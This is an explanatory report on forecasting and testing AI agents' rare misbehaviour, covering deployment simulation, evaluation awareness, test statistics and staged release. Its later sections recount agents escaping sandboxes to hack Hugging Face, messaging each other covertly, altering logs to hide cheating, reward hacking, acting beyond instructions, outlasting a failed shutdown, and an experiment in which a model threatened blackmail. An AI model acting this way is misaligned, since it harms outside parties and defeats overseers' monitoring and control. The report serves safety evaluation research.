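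The prompts are also unrepresentative of real use. Suppose the example agent fails on 10% of a set of difficult prompts. With that same score, users will see a failure in one task in 10,000 if one real task in 1,000 resembles the prompts, but in only one task in 10 million if one in a million does.

A well-known blackmail experiment shows how much a test can differ from ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was planning to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options until it occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) complained that year that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Defenders of the tests reply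 that extreme examples help identify real dangers. The experiment is good evidence that the model could blackmail someone under those conditions, but almost no evidence of how often it would do so in an office.

The remaining weakness is evaluation awareness. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then, its score measures only its behaviour in tests.

### Simulating a release in advance

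Williams and colleagues propose a method they call deployment simulation, which reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model. It has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
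3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The developer adds any new faults to its list and settles how AI graders will recognise each one. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

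Suppose a user once asked the old version of the example agent to free up space on a shared drive. The new version receives the same request after the same conversation, and a grader checks whether it tries to delete a colleague's archive. If the new version attempts something harmful outside its task in 3 of 300,000 simulated tasks, the developer forecasts a rate of 1 in 100,000, or about 2,000 attempts a week at full use. After a few weeks of real use, the developer would know whether the forecast was accurate.

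The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made forecasts for the last three. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results.

The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

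### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This older method covers nine categories of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, and the older method did so in 7.

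Three of the older method's six misses were in the extremism category, where none of its prompts made any model fail, so it could not predict a change. Without that category, the simulation would have been right 9 times out of 10 and the older method 7 times out of 10, a difference that could easily be luck.

The simulation also predicts actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

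Someone could also forecast that every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. On GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the scoring rule that the researchers had chosen in advance. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. A few of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, help explain this:

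| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it wrongly predicted that two other faults would become less common, which would have falsely reassured a developer who trusted it. It predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

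To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because these contained requests users had actually made to the model, any large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself, and most of the biggest errors did. The researchers estimate that with perfectly realistic conditions, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the real product's, and they have since corrected this. Forecasts for later models should show whether that was the main cause.

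The audit for new faults has had only one real test. It would have found calculator hacking before the release when run on the simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and an audit could easily miss something rarer. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The example agent's developer could therefore use the simulation to check the limit of 1 in 100,000 tasks on the model's attempts, but not the limit of 1 in 10 million on harmful actions that get past the scaffolding.

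The sample also left out company accounts, programming sessions and any conversation with an attached file. A sample with those gaps would omit most of the work people give the example agent.

#### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot. It may issue hundreds of commands, and the files and websites it used the first time will have changed before a test can repeat the task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

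Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had the model predict what each new command would have returned. To make its predictions realistic, they gave it the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and judged which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation was run without this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it was run with all of it. Random guessing would give about 50%.

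This version let OpenAI study GPT-5.5 before its staff began to rely on the model. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* also covers internal use, describing simulations of how models might behave when AI companies use them for safety research.

#### What outsiders can do

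Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. The OpenAI team tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for large problems, but would need the company's data for anything more precise. The research organisation Transluce has arranged some access of this kind. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

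### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete sessions to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

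| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copy calls the session a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8 to 76% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, usually from obvious signs such as an exam-style question, but not that it had noticed while it was working. In one group of alignment tests, the separate copy recognised practically every session as a test, but the model mentioned a test in its own reasoning in only 27% of them. In the rest, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed without writing it down.

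The cheating agent in the earlier example recognised only half its tests, so a run of passes was still useful evidence. On these figures, an agent as good at spotting tests as GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all the traditional ones, and even a long run of passes might be weak evidence. It would have much more trouble telling a simulation from real use.

That advantage may not last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats evaluation awareness as a limit on its fixed tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), citing that publication, reports that each generation of models is better at spotting tests. Newer models may therefore recognise a test setting that seemed real to earlier ones, and inconsistent tool results can reveal even a simulation that uses real conversations. This makes the 5.1% in the table a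 poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

#### Better or worse behaviour in tests

A November study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in records from OpenAI's Codex. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

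This may be because the models misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, they presumably took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the test only approximately matched real cases, and they tested only six models.

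Other results show the more familiar pattern, in which models behave better when told they are being tested or watched. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one test telling the model it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this as a couple of days' tentative work. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

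The effect of evaluation awareness varies between models, and it may raise scores in one test and lower them in another, so a developer can't correct for it by marking every score down by a fixed amount. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and thought that evaluation awareness could have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its own analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

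### Anthropic's advice on writing tests

Deployment simulation requires a large store of conversations, which most testers don't have, so they have to write their own tests. Anthropic found from experience that good tests are hard to build, and later published advice on writing them in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic argues that a test should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Many tests count refusals instead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model could score well on a count of refusals and still fail to help a person in crisis. Anthropic wants testers to count harmful answers and needless refusals separately. The example agent could pass every test of wrongful deletion by refusing to delete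 anything, and only the count of needless refusals would reveal the problem.

Predicting how a system will behave in use requires testers to decide what they are measuring before they begin, but many do not. Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than 400 benchmarks in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* and found that about half the papers did not clearly define what they were measuring.

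Anthropic also recommends testing models in long conversations, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic has a second model play the user, so that the conversation can develop, and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. If a model had a 1% chance of an inappropriate reply at each turn, independently of the other turns, it would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations.

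Deployment simulation might miss a fault that builds up over several of the new model's replies, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation and the old model wrote the earlier ones. In early experiments, the OpenAI team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, though that result may not hold for an agent that acts on its own mistakes for an hour.

#### Checking the graders

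A large test needs AI graders, which also make mistakes. In an account of Anthropic's advice, Kumari mentions graders that miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company. A grader may also pass a dangerous answer because it contains a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing graders' verdicts with those of human experts.

When faults are rare, even a very good grader can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose the example agent makes 10 harmful attempts in a million tasks, exactly the permitted rate. A grader that catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms, so the measured rate will be about 11 times the true one. People could review the roughly 110 flagged tasks in a day or two and remove the false alarms, but they would not find any attempts the grader missed. To estimate how many it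 misses, the testers have to mix in known examples of misbehaviour and see how many it catches.

Anthropic's last major recommendation is to report uncertainty, along with enough detail for others to repeat the test. If the old version of the agent failed 14 of 1,000 tests and the new one failed 10, the difference could easily be chance. Results can also depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice, and even on the order of the options, so a claim that the new version is safer should still hold when the options are reordered.

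### When the new system gets new kinds of work

A test can follow all of this advice and still cover the wrong tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings of a test. Deployment simulation addresses this by taking its settings from real use, but those settings come from use of the previous model.

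This worked fairly well for the GPT-5 series, a set of closely related models that people used for similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. Use changes over time even without a new model. The rate of a typical fault varied more between weeks of the same release than from one release to the next, though product updates may explain some of this.

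A forecast can be badly wrong even if only a small share of the system's tasks are new. Suppose the next version of the example agent can connect to users' bank accounts, and 5% of its tasks involve payments. On familiar tasks, it makes a harmful attempt once in 100,000, as the simulation predicted. On payments, which the developer could not simulate because no past conversation contains them, it makes a harmful attempt once in 1,000. The overall rate is then about 6 in 100,000, six times the forecast, and most of the harmful attempts involve payments.

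Past conversations contain some hints about what people will ask a new model to do, because people often ask for things the current model can't do. If users asked the old version to reconcile a year's accounts and it failed, testers can give the new version the same request and watch what it does. But testers can't replay requests that users will think of only after seeing the new version succeed.

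The model's inclinations may change along with its uses. Another limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that abilities and propensities might both change suddenly as models grow. A developer can reasonably use deployment simulation to predict how a modest update will behave on existing work. For a much more capable successor with new tools, the forecast covers only the work that stays the same.

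### Evidence from reasoning and internal states

A model's written reasoning can show why it behaved as it did, which may help predict what it will do elsewhere. Suppose two versions of the example agent both leave a private folder closed in every simulated task. The first version's reasoning usually mentions that the user gave no permission to open it, while the second's often mentions that somebody may be checking. The first version is more likely to leave the folder closed in an unfamiliar task.

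Some faults are hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues counted information as a fabricated fact if the model presented it as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise. Someone who saw only the answer could not distinguish this from an honest mistake. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

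The researchers expect a model's reasoning to reveal its intentions in most cases today, but they caution that later models may reason in ways that are harder to read, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. This is also why OpenAI's guidelines keep written reasoning away from automated graders during training.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Each unit produces a number called an activation as the model runs, and researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what patterns of activations represent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such tools on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the internal evidence from each audit session, and a judge scored how strongly it connected the model's awareness of a test to its behavior. The score was high enough to count as a connection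 in 43% of sessions, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

This method can find awareness that the model never writes down. However, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to discount the audit's results. Experiments like peralice's measure an effect on behaviour, but so far only in one artificial setting. A developer would need to compare behaviour with and without awareness across many kinds of task.

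Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a more direct approach, in which researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. They check whether this works in settings very unlike the training, including whether it can uncover misalignment introduced by later training. The researchers can know the right answer in such a test, but nobody knows it for a new model, so a clean result could mean either that the model has no hidden fault or that the method missed it.

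Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted assessors to verify what a system is trying to do, and these methods are the closest developers have come. The methods can better inform forecasts about new kinds of work, but testers can read a model's reasoning and activations only on tasks they have run. Before connecting the example agent to real bank accounts, the developer still has to build a mock bank, give the agent realistic payments to make, and examine how it decides what to do with the money.

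## Calculating how many tests are enough

Suppose the example agent makes 10,000 payments in the mock bank without a mistake. The developer still needs to know how high the true error rate could be. Elementary probability gives an answer, but it depends on assumptions that tend not to hold for general systems.

### The rule of three

If each payment goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n payments all go right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The developer looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

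(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n tests without a failure. For the 10,000 test payments, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If 5% of the agent's 200 million weekly tasks involve payments, it could pass every test and still make about 3,000 wrong payments a week.

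"95% confidence" means that an agent above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

The developer's requirement of no more than one harmful action in 10 million tasks therefore calls for about 30 million tests with no harmful actions. If each takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish them in three weeks. An agent that only just met the requirement would still take 20 harmful actions a week at full use.

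Finding a kind of fault nobody has named yet takes more data. For their forecasts by deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues preregistered 2.86 in 100,000 as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new fault in real use. They had about 700,000 samples and assumed that their audit would find any fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one was at most 5%. If the lowest rate an audit could reliably detect were similar, at 3 in 100,000, the example agent could have a fault that occurs up to 6,000 times a week without the audit reliably finding it.

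### When some tests fail

A failure during testing doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests needed. If k tests fail, the developer finds the expected number of failures, m = np, at which k or fewer would be only 5% likely:

e<sup>−m</sup> × (1 + m + m<sup>2</sup>/2 + … + m<sup>k</sup>/k!) = 0.05

With no failures m is 3, as before. For a limit of 1 in 10 million, the results are:

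| Failures seen | Tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |
| 10 | 170 million |

A developer that allows no failures will reject many good agents. An agent that fails half as often as the requirement permits would get through 30 million tests without a failure only 22% of the time. If the developer ran 78 million tests and allowed up to three failures, the same agent would pass 45% of the time. The developer must choose the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before testing, because adding tests until the count looks good will pass bad agents more than 5% of the time.

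### What a prior belief adds

A developer usually has some idea of how reliable the agent is before testing it. Bayesian statistics expresses that idea as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a gamma distribution for the prior, with two adjustable numbers, a and b, and an average failure rate of a/b. After x failures in n tests, the average becomes (a + x)/(b + n).

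When a is 1, the prior has the same effect as b extra tests without a failure. If b is zero, the developer gets the rule of three again, but now as a direct statement about the failure rate, which has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

Suppose the developer can run only 1 million tests and all of them are clean. To be 95% sure that the agent meets its limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer needs a prior equivalent to another 29 million clean tests. A developer with that prior would have been 94.5% sure before the first test. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer needs a strong prior to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for another million hours without failing. One prior that is strong enough would have given it a 46% chance before the first 1,000 hours.

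A good track record justifies only a modest prior. If n earlier products all succeeded and the developer knew nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful versions of the agent, that would be 6/7, or 86%. The formula assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

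### Limits from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculate that it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

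Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analyse data from a command and control system whose estimated time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

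Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how much test driving would show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

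That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common, so two months of driving without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Tests are therefore most useful for the most common harms, which are usually the less serious ones.

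Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers could establish very high reliability for some systems, such as one that receives only one input a day and could be run through each test in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers attribute to them, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

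Running enough tests is more feasible for the example agent than for aircraft software, since 30 million tests are expensive but possible. Applying Starr's design target for nuclear power to the agent would mean one death in 100 billion tasks, which would require 300 billion clean tasks, or 30 years of full use. Littlewood and Strigini note that even where cheap computing makes huge numbers of tests possible, engineers still have to ask whether the test environment is accurate and whether the software that checks the results is correct.

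### How a general system breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, that the system stays the same and that somebody notices every failure.

New uses make the requests an agent receives less like its tests. If only 1% of requests are of a kind missing from the tests, doing harm in 1 in 100,000 of those would use up the agent's entire allowance of harm in 1 in 10 million requests overall.

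The tests may also not be independent of each other. A test team might write 30,000 tasks and use software to produce 1,000 variations of each. If the agent handles every variation of a task the same way, the team has only 30,000 independent results, which support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

#### Failures that happen together

Every copy of the agent runs on the same weights, so a web page that misleads one copy may mislead thousands on the same day. Suppose the agent takes the permitted number of harmful actions, about 1,000 a year, but takes them all on one day. A developer that watched four weeks of full use would have a 92% chance of seeing none. Using the rule of three, the developer would then conclude from 800 million tasks without harm that the failure rate is below 1 in 267 million, when the true rate is about 27 times that limit.

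Software engineers once hoped to prevent shared failures by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Copies of one model have far more in common than programs by different teams, so a developer has even less reason to assume that the copies fail independently.

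Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. The same problem can affect safeguards. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of the agent's harmful attempts. If their misses were independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 would get past both. But suppose instead that 2% of attempts are hard to recognise, each monitor independently misses half of these, and neither misses any others. Each monitor still misses 1% overall, but 1 attempt in 200 now gets past both, 50 times as many.

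#### Updates and hidden failures

An update can invalidate earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in it. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the fault, so the example agent's developer can't safely assume that most of the old results still apply. If it released a version every two weeks and tested each one from scratch, it would need 780 million clean tests a year.

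A test also counts for less if the agent recognises it and behaves well for that reason, or if the grader would have missed a failure. If r is the share of tests in which the agent behaves well because it recognises them, and g is the share of failures that the grader catches, n clean tests are worth only

n × (1 − r) × g.

Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and the grader catches half the failures. Then 30 million tests with no detected failures provide only as much evidence as 1.5 million tests that the agent doesn't recognise and a perfect grader scores, and the agent could take as many as 400 harmful actions a week.

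### Needing fewer tests

One remedy is to avoid relying on extreme reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The developer of the example agent can similarly deny the agent access to any system where one mistake could kill someone, since no practical number of tests would justify that access.

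Ranking the remaining failures by severity shows where tests are most useful. Checking a limit of one stray email in 10,000 tasks takes only 30,000 clean tests. For more serious harms, the developer can concentrate on the tasks where they could happen. If only 2% of tasks use tools that could cause such harm, an overall limit of 1 in 10 million becomes 1 in 200,000 for those tasks, and 600,000 clean tests are enough. They are no longer enough if the agent finds a way to do the same harm in the other 98%. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for rare failures, in which testers deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

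#### Testing the layers separately

The developer has already divided its requirement between the model, which may attempt a harmful action in at most 1 task in 100,000, and the scaffolding, which must stop at least 99 of every 100 attempts. By the rule of three, the model must complete about 300,000 tasks without attempting a harmful action, and the scaffolding must stop about 300 attempts in a row. The total is roughly a hundredth of the original 30 million tests. The developer can then be at least 90% confident that both limits hold, because each set of tests has a 5% chance of passing a component that doesn't meet its limit.

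Testers can multiply the two rates even if the layers don't fail independently, as long as they measure the scaffolding on the kinds of attempt the model really makes. But if a model passes 300,000 tasks cleanly, there are no attempts to replay, so testers have to provoke or invent some, and these may be easier to stop than real ones. If the scaffolding contains several monitors, testers should run them all on the same attempts and count how often they all fail on the same one. To show that this happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need 30,000 attempts, even if each monitor rarely fails by itself.

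#### Raising use in steps

A developer can also limit how many people an undiscovered fault affects by releasing the agent to fewer users at first. Suppose 300,000 clean tests of the whole agent show that it takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If each user gives it 20 tasks in the first week, it could take up to 2,000 harmful actions that week with 10 million users, but at most about two with 10,000 users.

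Each period of clean use then provides evidence for the next increase:

| Users | Tasks in four weeks | Highest likely failure rate if all are clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 8 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 million | 80 million | 1 in 27 million |

If a developer multiplies use by s after w weeks without a failure, it should expect no more than 3s/w failures in the following week. For example, if use increases tenfold after four weeks without a failure, the upper limit is 7.5 failures. With 1 million users, the developer could see as many as three harmful actions in four weeks and still be 95% confident that the agent meets its requirement.

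Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before self-driving cars are widely used, with rules that regulators revise as they learn more. During a pilot, the public bears some of the risk that tests could not rule out. Littlewood and Strigini say that accepting looser requirements early in a system's life is a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

The steps also depend on the same assumptions as the tests. The developer has to keep the agent unchanged for the 12 weeks in the table or show that its updates have done no harm. Early users may be more careful than later ones, and criminals have less reason to attack an agent with 10,000 users than one with 10 million. A failure that affects every copy may not appear until the last step, so the developer should keep a way to stop them all at once.

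## Deciding whether to train, test and use the system internally

To run 30 million tests, the developer has to let the example agent act 30 million times. If it does something harmful in one of those tests and the sandbox fails, an outsider could be hurt before the agent has any customers. The developer's own staff will also use the agent before release, often with wider permissions than a customer would get.

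### How a system can do harm before release

Because developers switch off some safeguards for capability evaluations, the testers work with a version that lacks the protections customers rely on.

Letting staff use the system creates different risks. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. An agent with that access may also help to build its successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how such an agent could fudge experimental results or hide inconvenient ones. Researchers would struggle to notice, because they run experiments when they don't know the answer. An employee with access to a version that refuses nothing could also use it for a cyberattack.

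Suppose 2,000 employees each give the example agent 100 tasks a week. If it attempts something harmful in 1 task in 100,000 and the scaffolding stops 99% of these attempts, about one harmful action a year will get through, compared with two a week without the scaffolding.

In an interview with Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared an escaped model to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

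### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Some of the agents left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

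According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training started leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service in May, although most were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

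Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. It says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

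According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

#### What the agents were trying to do

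OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without exploiting the software. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI gives more weight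 to the search for solutions. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flags.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. This fits Christiano's description of systems that seek high scores.

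Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions to hide the cheating from the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small alterations. An assessor relying on these records therefore needs a copy that the agent can't access.

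The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's network. The investigators have fairly good evidence about what the attacking agents were trying to achieve during the attack, but they couldn't investigate how the behaviour had developed.

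### Incidents in other settings

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that those models ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic applies to its public versions. Meta has reported a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

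The long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff had misbehaved in practical work. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. NDTV Profit reports that the model posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions allowed only Slack. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, by Transformer's estimate at least ten weeks after it happened.

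On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The automatic shutdown then failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

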